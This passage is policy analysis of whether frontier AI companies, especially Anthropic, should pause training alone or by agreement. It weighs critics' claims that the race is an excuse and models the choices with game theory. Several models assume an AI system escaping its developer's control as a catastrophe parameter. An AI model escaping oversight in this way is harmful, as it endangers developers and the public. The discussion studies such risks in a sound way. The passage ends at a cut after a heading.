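A company that defines its own pause could define it so loosely that nothing changes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, makes this complaint about Anthropic's delay, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the prospectus it filed on 26 October mentions a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Rivals can hardly respond to a pause they can't observe. Embedded evaluators could confirm that the runs had stopped if the company let them publish what they saw, so Irving's plan would work better at a company that had already let such evaluators in.

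Even a visible pause by one company might accomplish little. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes this argument and quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. A pause with an end date has a further weakness, since a rival that knows the company will be back in six weeks can wait for the pause to end.

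A post on LessWrong, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, calls this reasoning plausible but fundamentally wrong, because it ignores many of the effects a pause could have. If a leading company gave up income because it could not make its next model safe, and said it did not think anyone else could either, legislators would have much better evidence than another essay could give them. Employees at other companies would ask their managers why their own companies were continuing. Musk, Altman and Hassabis supported slower progress in general in their September statements, so their companies would also have to explain why they rejected it when a competitor went first.

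Companies sometimes copy each other's safety measures. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this less than Altman had pledged. But admitting assessors is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training, so this example is only weak evidence that a rival would copy a pause.

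The remaining objection is that the company would lose its lead and therefore its influence on safety. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said on 29 September that "You can't do safety from second place". Shapira (2026) discusses this line with the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. Heck has a point if safety means studying the strongest models before anyone else does, or having enough of a lead to stop and fix them.

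The argument that a company needs to be in the lead is much less convincing as a claim about influence. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", which means showing that responsible practices are possible and pressing others to adopt them. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei himself admits a company can do this from second place or a shared first. If a second-placed company were good enough to attract recruits, they could still tell its rivals that they had chosen it for its practices. Anthropic itself was behind Google on the Artificial Analysis index from late October until its next release in November, and nobody suggests that its safety work stopped during that time.

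The lead over China is a separate issue, but ChinaTalk concludes that American developers could slow down and lose less of that lead than many people think.

### Why a promise may be harder to get than a pause

A company might prefer a conditional pledge to a unilateral pause, since the pledge would never require it to stop alone. Activists who can't get a pause might therefore ask for the pledge as a smaller concession.

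Irving denies that the pledge is strictly easier to get. A company that makes one must promise to act later on ambiguous evidence, which it can interpret only by reasoning about its rivals' strategies. He argues that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

For example, suppose Anthropic promises to stop if OpenAI and Google do. OpenAI then ends its large training runs but continues its small experiments. Google announces a halt the week after it finishes a new model, when it had little left to train. Anthropic's managers have to decide whether either company has really stopped, whether one of them is training in secret, and what each would do if Anthropic kept its promise. Any manager who wanted to carry on could find a respectable reason to keep training. If Anthropic paused alone instead, its managers would only have to decide about their own training runs, which they can see.

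Anthropic has described the same difficulty. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports on a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute. They called for a system that would let governments and developers decide together when to slow down. They warned that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". They thought a collective pause would probably need competing labs to check on one another. A conditional pledge would need similar checks to establish whether its condition had been met.

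Irving's plan only partly avoids this problem. When the set time runs out, the company still has to decide whether others have followed, and the evidence will be just as ambiguous as it would be under a pledge. But by then it will have paused for at least some weeks, and its rivals will have had something definite to respond to, whereas a company that is unsure whether the condition of its pledge has been met will go on training.

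Still, this does not make a pause easier to get than a pledge. A pause sets the company back immediately, and a newly listed company has to explain that setback to its shareholders. A board may well sign the pledge because it expects never to have to keep it. Irving's argument is about pledges that a company means to honour. Activists who want such a pledge should ask who will decide whether its condition has been met, and on what evidence.

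### If every company thinks it is the good one

Buterin's objection to Plan C is more about what happens when many developers reason as Alexander wants the careful ones to than about what one pause would achieve. He claims only medium confidence in his conclusion.

In his summary of Plan C, the careful companies race until AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, then agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. Buterin compares the plan with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who argues for much the same thing in openly domineering terms. Alexander's version is wiser and more careful in tone, but Buterin thinks the two plans are functionally "basically the exact same thing". In both, powerful AI is dangerous, "we" are the good guys, and so "we" should accelerate before the bad guys get there.

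Buterin tests this against a moral principle, learned partly from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If only one careful company adopts the rule "we are good, so we must lead", it may use its lead well, but if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers all adopt it, they all accelerate, and each can cite the others as its reason. The rule offers no way to settle which of them is right, because every company that follows it has already judged itself to be good.

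Buterin also borrows Alexander's distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Logical debate is asymmetric because, in good conditions, it helps whoever has the better case, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for either side. Buterin objects that Plan C has none of the merits of an asymmetric weapon. A lead in AI is just as useful to a careless company as to a careful one, and careful companies are no more likely to get it, and may even be less likely if care slows them down.

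Buterin thinks people in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI circles have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, a small coalition trusts its own members to win and to use the victory well, while a large one looks for terms that outsiders could also accept. Outsiders have good reason to distrust a small coalition. Buterin sympathizes with Chinese and other developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can run the models. If a few people in one country say they must control the most important technology in the world, everyone else has a reason to build their own. Their race to lead can therefore create some of the competition they use to justify the race.

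Alexander could reply that this criticism treats unequal companies as equals. Some are more careful than others, and it would hardly be fair for the careful ones to give up their lead because careless companies also think well of themselves. Dropping the rule alone doesn't help either if every other company keeps following it. Buterin shows that the world would be better off if all the companies dropped the rule, which is an argument for an agreement but not yet for one company going first.

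This reply is strong if outsiders can tell which company is more careful. At the end of 2026, they mostly have to rely on what the companies publish about themselves and on a small number of accidents. "The most careful company should lead" would be a better rule if someone other than the companies applied it, and embedded evaluators might one day provide the evidence to do so. Until then, a company that uses its own carefulness as an argument is asking the public to trust its judgement on the question where it has the most to gain.

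Buterin's summary also reveals a practical weakness in Plan C. The careful companies are supposed to agree to pause just when the prize is largest and a few days' advantage might decide the outcome. If they can trust one another then, it is hard to see why they can't agree to a much smaller pause now. Agreement may be easier later, since the danger may be more obvious and fewer companies may still be competing. But companies that have spent years trying to overtake one another will have had little practice at stopping together. A limited pause now would give them some practice and show, before it becomes critical, which companies respond.

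### What would make a first move worthwhile

Unless one believes the moral duty to stop is absolute, the case for stopping first depends on facts about the race. Its supporters have to show that a pause would change what others do, or that the company would lose little if others ignored it. If the company would lose less, a smaller effect on others is enough to justify the pause.

In the first set of invented figures used earlier for Alexander's argument, the careful companies' permanent exit had to raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to about 47% to make up for the loss. Suppose instead that they pause for six weeks, nobody joins them, and the chance that things go well without a global pause falls only from 50% to 48%. The six-week pause would then need to raise the chance of a global pause to only about 24%. If the six-week pause did no lasting harm, any increase in that chance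 would justify it on safety grounds.

The increase could also come from legislation. A pause that persuaded Congress to bind all the companies would work just as well as one that rivals joined voluntarily, even if every competitor ignored it until the law passed.

A failed pause could also do harm beyond the lost weeks. Rivals and legislators might treat it as proof that nobody follows a company that pauses, and the company's board would be harder to persuade the next time, when the danger might be greater. A company that intends to pause only once therefore has to choose a moment when others are likely to respond and make the pause long and visible enough for them to do so.

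## The view that the race is an excuse

Kaplan and Irving disagree about what a careful company should do, but both accept that its rivals limit its choices. Other critics doubt this, and think the companies started the race, profit from it, and now cite it to avoid steps they could take today. If they are right, "we would slow down if the others did" is a starting position in a negotiation, and activists should keep up the pressure.

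### Who made the race

Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, replied to Amodei's September essay five days later in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive complained about. It had just had two profitable quarters, was beating OpenAI, and boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf believes that Amodei's worry is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and that he "is not worried enough to delay going public."

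Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to treating that competition as inevitable. He argues that a handful of companies race for market share and investors' money because nobody stops them, and that regulation could change what is profitable. He wants the government to write and enforce the rules because he expects companies to favour rules that suit them and to revise their own proposals once those proposals constrain them.

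Anthropic plainly created some of the pressure it faces. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, points to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments in the footnotes to Anthropic's financial disclosures, most of them stretching into the 2030s. A company that has promised to spend that much needs its income to keep growing, so a delay hurts it more than it otherwise would, which raises what Luders calls its concession costs.

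David Sacks denies that competition prevents the leading AI companies from slowing down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post in which he told Amodei and Altman, "You guys are the frontier." He argued that their two companies had a duopoly on the best models and, by their own account, were pulling further ahead, so they could slow down whenever they liked. He also thought slowing down would be good business, because a model that helped someone carry out a damaging cyberattack would expose its developer to huge liability claims, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

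Two companies that control the frontier together can still race each other. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI can take its customers. Sacks's duopoly was also short-lived, since Google led the Artificial Analysis index by the end of October. His point about liability is better. If unsafe models drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, a company that takes time to make its models safer recovers some of the expense, and slowing down costs less than the companies suggest.

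### The cartel argument

In October, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that pacing would create a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to hold back production or keep prices up. The leading companies spend enormous sums on training because they are racing one another. If they all slowed down, they could cut that spending "without having to fear being overtaken by hungrier competitors". New rules would also impose costs that large companies could afford but new ones could not.

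The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Each company gains enough from such a rule to lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to oppose it.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier. The American Conservative uses the example of railway cartels, which lobbied for a law requiring published rates because it would expose members that secretly gave discounts. The magazine argues that embedded evaluators would likewise show each AI company whether the others were keeping to the agreed pace.

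It also warns of an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". The phrase comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws increased their sales. Activists who back Anthropic's proposals would be the Baptists.

The American Conservative makes a serious argument about who gains from pacing, but it doesn't show that the race is an excuse. The argument depends on the race being real, because companies need a cartel only if each would lose by holding back alone. Amodei says the same about slowing down, so the article largely accepts his account of the race even though it doubts his motives.

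### The timing

Tech Trenches lines up Anthropic's warnings with its business calendar:

| Warning | Business event |
|---|---|
| 4 June: Jack Clark co-writes an essay on AI that builds itself | 1 June: confidential filing for a share listing |
| 12 September: Amodei asks the industry to slow down | 22 September: release of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 30 November: Amodei proposes a legal speed limit | 19 November: shares begin trading |

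The author admits that he can't prove anyone planned these dates, and the coincidences are less striking than they look. Amar Ujala counted 44 new models from four companies by mid-November, an average of about one per company every four weeks. If a company spaced its releases evenly at that rate, roughly two dates in three would fall within ten days of a release.

Frightening people may not help to sell shares, either. According to Townhall, CNBC reported before the listing that Anthropic's prospectus would list a backlash against AI as a business risk, and Amodei's warnings could add to that backlash. The shares did rise about 7% on the morning of his November essay, but a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

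Amodei also gave such warnings long before Anthropic had shares to sell. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, notes that Amodei called for regulation before he had the power to bring it about. Alberto thinks a person can have investors to satisfy and still care about other things.

Critics can also find almost any timing suspicious. Karpf criticizes Anthropic for not delaying its listing. OpenAI delayed its listing and cited safety among its reasons, but The American Conservative suspects that safety was an excuse and that the real reason was OpenAI's growing losses.

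### Testing the critics' predictions

If the race is only an excuse, we should expect companies to refuse even steps that require little sacrifice, because they don't really want to be safer. If they want a cartel, they should ask only for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. If their warnings are marketing, they should accept restraint only when they give up nothing.

#### Cheap steps

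The companies have taken some of these steps. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six outside researchers the same access as its employees to its internal systems and safety practices. Anthropic also plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to expand independent testing of AI. The American Conservative describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion to evaluate it, but The Korea Times reports that Accenture is also investing $1 billion.

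Karpf expects little from evaluators whom a company lets in voluntarily. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours do will eventually apply to work there, and those who earn as much will depend on money from the company's backers. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have the backing of the government, which can impose fines.

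The first long visit partly supports his view. The research institute METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

So the prediction fails, but it was a weak test. A company looking for an excuse not to stop would gladly take steps that require little sacrifice, because they make the excuse easier to believe.

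#### Rules that burden rivals more

When Amodei published his November proposals, Sacks called them regulatory capture. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes Sacks's complaint that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many small developers of custom models cannot. However, Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of those developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

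The threshold is less help to a company trying to catch up with the leaders. With much less money than Anthropic, it would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators, and wait the same 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The rules Amodei wants could therefore protect the leaders from their nearest challengers, even though the rules exempt start-ups.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, by contrast, would be gentle on everyone, including Anthropic. Blocking a model would require an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer from blocking its model. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill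 already before the House. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, sees a similar preference for weak rules in California, where Anthropic opposed one safety bill in 2024 and later endorsed a far weaker one.

Anthropic's draft bill looks like an attempt to limit the government's power over the company, which is a different fault from trying to burden its rivals. Anthropic has some reason to fear that power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies have offered. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock's suggestion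 that someone who takes safety seriously might still deny strong shutdown powers to a president who could abuse them, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei went further, proposing five principles that would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals and let the government block both training and releases. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with the new rules to shield companies from lawsuits. This last point answers Townhall's complaint that the September essay left out liability. The proposals also answer Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the public to let the industry regulate itself. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning that nobody should trust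 big technology companies to do so.

Still, a company risks little by asking for a strict law that Congress is unlikely to pass. The chances of passage may improve in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. If Anthropic then lobbies for the November principles in a bill with a real chance of passing, the cartel argument will look much weaker. If its lobbyists return to something like the October draft, Karpf will have been right that Anthropic keeps its proposals only until they get in its way.

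#### Restraint that costs something

Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. His main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. He estimates that this probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. If that is right, the prediction that companies restrain themselves only when they lose nothing by it is false. The estimate comes from the company, but Anthropic did publicly announce the model in April and call it too dangerous for the public.

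Other cases fit the prediction better. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, when rivals were close and keeping the pledge might have started to hurt its business. Its voluntary 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. Although it postponed a training run, it released Claude Fable 5.2 on schedule, ten days before its shares began trading.

The gap between 14 days and 60 has two possible explanations. The company may really be trapped by the race, so it does a little alone and asks for a law that would make everyone do more. Or it may only want to look careful, and be asking for a law it doesn't expect to get. We can tell these apart by how hard the company works to get the law passed.

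### Motive and constraint

Much of the critics' evidence is about why the companies talk about the race. Whether a company would lose by slowing down alone is a separate question that depends on how quickly its customers would leave and how far a month's delay would set it back.

Suppose the owner of a fishing boat says he can't cut his catch while the other boats keep fishing. He also wants a quota that only existing boats can share, which would keep newcomers out. His neighbours have good reason to read its terms closely, because he would profit from it. But he may still be right that the stock is collapsing and that the other boats would catch whatever he left.

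Anthropic may well be in the same position. Activists who think so can accept its account of the race without accepting its bill. They would support rules that bind every company, insist that someone other than Anthropic write them, and judge the company by whether it backs a rule that gives it no advantage. Anthropic could have done so with the FRONTIER Act but circulated a weaker draft instead, which is better evidence against the company than the dates of its essays.

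Karpf's point that the companies created the race themselves also matters, even though the race still constrains them. Anthropic can't easily back out of the $900 billion it has already promised to spend, but it can decline to promise more. Activists could ask any frontier company to stop signing commitments that it can meet only by growing without interruption. This would not slow any training run today, but it would be a smaller sacrifice than a pause and would leave the company freer to agree to a pause later.

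## Which game the companies are playing

Sacks thinks the leading AI companies could slow down without much harm to themselves, while Amodei thinks a company that slowed down alone would be overtaken. They disagree about payoffs, meaning how well off a company ends up given its own choice and its rival's. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show what follows from each view, but not which view is right. With some payoffs, pausing unilaterally is irrational whatever the rival does. With slightly different payoffs, a company should pause if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

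### If racing always pays

Suppose two frontier companies each decide whether to race or pause, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one company's payoffs, which cover everything its managers care about, in invented units. Its rival faces the same table.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, each does best if it races while its rival pauses, because it can take the rival's customers. That outcome is worth 4 to the company that races and 0 to the one that pauses. If both pause, both keep their place and the danger falls, which is worth 3 to each. If both race, each gets 1. Racing is therefore one point better whatever the rival does, so both companies race, although both would prefer a joint pause.

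Now suppose that protests, boycotts and resignations reduce a company's payoff from racing by d. That payoff becomes 4 − d if the rival pauses and 1 − d if the rival races. In both cases, pausing is at least as good as racing only if d is 1 or more, so the pressure needed doesn't depend on what the company expects its rival to do. If d is 0.9, the company still does better by racing.

### If racing alone is dangerous

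The payoff of 4 assumes that a company can benefit from winning, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control can harm the developer along with everyone else. Suppose the managers account for this risk and value racing alone at only 2.5.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 2.5 | 1 |

The company now does better by matching its rival, pausing if the rival pauses and racing if it races. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both companies pause and one where both race, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

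Let p be the company's confidence, between 0 and 1, that its rival will pause. Pausing is worth 3p on average. Racing is worth 2.5p + 1(1 − p) − d, or 1 + 1.5p − d. Pausing is therefore at least as good when

p ≥ (1 − d) / 1.5

Without pressure, the company needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will pause before it will pause too, but with a disruption cost of 0.4, it needs to be only 40% confident. A company that gave its rival an even chance of pausing would therefore race without the pressure and pause with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the company would still race under the same pressure.

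In the prisoner's dilemma, activists must therefore make up the company's whole loss from pausing, here one point. In the assurance game, they only have to raise the company's confidence that its rival will pause, or lower the confidence it needs, until it has enough to pause too. Publicising what a rival has already stopped could be decisive in the assurance game, but would be wasted effort in the prisoner's dilemma. Activists would also do well to put pressure on both companies at once, since a company that sees its rival under pressure has more reason to expect the rival to pause.

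### Which game the leaders describe

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes two of the companies' leaders at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis said he would probably advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Hassabis's answer fits the assurance game, where a company would rather pause than race if it is sure its rivals will pause too. Amodei's preference fits either game, because even in the prisoner's dilemma both companies prefer a joint pause to a joint race. His worry about enforcement points towards the prisoner's dilemma, because in an assurance game a company that has evidence the others have paused doesn't need to be forced to pause. But a leader's public remarks may not reveal how his company would choose.

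In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people who favour racing are wrong to assume a prisoner's dilemma. In their view, racing raises the risk of disaster, the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. They also warn readers to trust only the order of the numbers in their payoff tables. The same caution applies here. Cutting the payoff from racing alone to 2.5 changes the game because 2.5 is less than 3, whereas a cut to 3.1 would have left the prisoner's dilemma in place. The two-thirds threshold depends on the exact numbers, which nobody has measured for a real company.

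### A race to cut corners

Real companies can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

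A team gets 1 for a safe win and 0 for a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to safety, e is the teams' enmity, and n is the number of teams. With μ set at 1, two fully hostile teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five face an 80% chance. If the two teams were half as hostile, the chance would fall to zero. The percentages are artificial, but they illustrate why a company that hates losing will take more risks, and why adding competitors can increase the danger.

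In this model, a fully hostile team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success, so it has little reason to hold back. The result is much less alarming when applied to companies whose leaders would rather lose to a competitor than die in a disaster.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while all three worked at OpenAI. The paper focuses on companies and lists five factors that help them develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will do the same. Four correspond to the payoffs in the assurance game, and the fifth, high trust, is the confidence p. The table shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time by half a point, without any disruption cost.

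| Factor | Change to the assurance game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High shared gains from cooperating | Joint pause worth 3.5, not 3 | One half |
| Small losses if others don't cooperate | Pausing alone worth 0.5, not 0 | One half |
| Small gains from exploiting others | Racing alone worth 2, not 2.5 | One half |
| High shared losses if nobody cooperates | Joint race worth 0.5, not 1 | One half |

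Each change lowers the confidence needed from two thirds to one half. A disruption cost of 0.5 lowers it further, to one third, because it makes racing less attractive whatever the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of these half-point changes would stop either company from racing.

The payoff from racing alone may already be lower than the companies fear. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that enters a market late can use the leader's research and knows more about what customers and regulators want. If those advantages are large, a company that pauses loses less by letting another go first. They don't predict that this will happen in AI, and they analyse the more pessimistic case in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

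They also warn against assuming that companies care only about profit. They make that assumption to study a bad case, but they find it implausible and fear that it could become self-fulfilling. In the assurance game, for example, a company that believes its rivals care only about money will be less confident that they will pause, so it will race too.

### When disaster is worse than losing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause, where a disaster can be far worse than losing the race. The preprint, by researchers at KU Leuven and other institutions, has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the derivations are in the appendix, so anyone can check them.

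The model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of losing control of the AI, as a multiple of the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, which makes it harder to be sure that the more capable side will win.

A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, so it reflects opinion rather than a measured rate. They use these variables to derive how bad a loss of control must be before a state prefers to pause. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states.

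| Conditions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a state races no matter what its rival does if it considers a loss of control less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and for evenly matched states it is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, called Trust. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, both states pause without needing assurance. A fourth world, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, can't arise between evenly matched states.

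The lower rows show why talk of a decisive victory is harmful if people believe it. According to a column in The New Indian Express, Donald Trump's phrase "Whoever wins AI, wins" sets the winner's advantage to its maximum. Lowering that advantage to 0.7 halves the cost of disaster at which a joint pause becomes stable. Uncertainty about who will win has a similar effect, because a state that can't be sure of winning expects to gain less from a sprint.

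Companies differ from states in what they have to lose. A company that cared only about its business would count a disaster as the loss of that business. In the model, its cost of losing control would be zero. With evenly matched companies and low uncertainty, it would then pause alongside its rival only if the winner's advantage were below about 0.4. A company whose leaders also value human survival could put the cost far higher. Karpf's doubts about whether Amodei's fears outweigh his commercial ambitions are therefore relevant both to Amodei's honesty and to which game Anthropic is playing.

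### More than two companies

Each of the five frontier companies has four rivals. Suppose a pause is worth 3 if all four join and 0 if any of them races. If the rivals decide independently, a company must be about 90% confident that each will join to be two-thirds confident that all four will. With a disruption cost of 0.4, it still needs to be about 80% confident in each.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty, since the companies watch one another and one pause might make the next more likely. Fudenberg and Koh describe how one pause could lead to others if every company sees at once when another stops, and stopping is permanent. Once the technology is dangerous enough, the last company still racing would rather stop than continue after its rivals have stopped. The second-to-last company knows this, so it can safely stop too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier company,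 back to the first. Adding more companies adds steps to the argument but doesn't change the result.

The chain breaks if one company sees less danger than the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few were near the frontier, so activists don't need to persuade all 72, but a pause among the leaders would give the others time to catch up.

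### Moves that rivals can answer

The two-company tables describe a single choice, but real companies can change course every few weeks. This makes restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company starts by pausing, but races permanently once the other races. A company that cheats gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Pausing is the better choice if the company values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. With a disruption cost of 0.4, a fifth is enough. Pressure too weak to change either company's choice in a single round can therefore help to keep a pause going, though it doesn't give either company a reason to start one.

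How much a company values the next round depends partly on whether it expects one. A company has little reason to fear retaliation if it thinks recursive self-improvement will soon decide the race. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies continually need to stay ahead. Companies in such a race still have a reason to hurry, but they also face their rivals' responses in later rounds.

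*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this in more detail, with two companies that care only about profit. Each can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and can change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at top speed. There is no danger while the leading company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits, and this risk stays the same or rises as the AI gets further ahead of safety research.

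If the risk is low relative to the profits from racing, the companies race. If it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer stable, and they can limit development to the pace of safety research. In between, either pattern can last, as in the assurance game. Faster safety research and more patient companies both make restraint easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example from the middle range that resembles a failed limited unilateral pause. A company with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research, but its rival keeps racing. Once the rival has caught up, the company starts racing again. Its payoff is 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing down was irrational, but it lowered the company's payoff by only about 1.5%. The figures are illustrative, but an irrational pause need not bring a large loss, and a modest disruption cost could make up for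 one of this size.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company can train a model long before releasing it. If safety research moves at half of full speed and a rival learns of new models six months late, a company that cheats can gain three months of full-speed work before the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information about capabilities made a disaster more likely, because teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others chose. A team that learns its rival is close behind can only cut corners on safety. When companies can respond, information also lets them punish cheating, which makes cheating less tempting. Evaluators would therefore help a pause more by reporting whether a training run has stopped than by ranking the companies'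 models.

### Unequal leads

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a clear lead makes the winner safer. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A fully hostile leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one tied with its nearest rival takes no precautions. This supports Plan C for a careful company with a long lead, but no company has such a lead at present.

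A small lead makes the company behind less willing to pause than it would be at parity, according to the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, although they describe racing as dominant near parity. In their winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, if the leader would win 73% of the time when both companies act alike, the laggard joins a pause only if it considers disaster at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. At parity, the threshold is 1.6. The laggard has less to lose by refusing because it would probably lose the race even after a joint pause. A leader that expects the laggard to race will race too.

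With a larger lead, the leader may pause even if its rival keeps racing. If the leader would win 88% of the time, it pauses against a racing rival once disaster is about 1.4 times as bad as a win is good, but the laggard keeps racing until the figure reaches 3.6. Between those two figures, the game is Subversion. Aditya Sinha's New Indian Express column calls Amodei's September essay "a Subversion document", because Amodei assumes that China will keep racing and seeks to widen the gap with export controls. Sinha argues that the laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of disaster, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support his argument, since a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to pause, though also less likely to win.

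This suggests that the leading company is not always the best one to try to persuade. A second- or third-placed company may need more persuading, and the leader may be waiting for it to agree. However, the lead can change within weeks, so a company that is behind today may reasonably expect to be ahead next month. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a joint pause is more stable when neither side knows who is ahead.

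### When companies disagree about the danger

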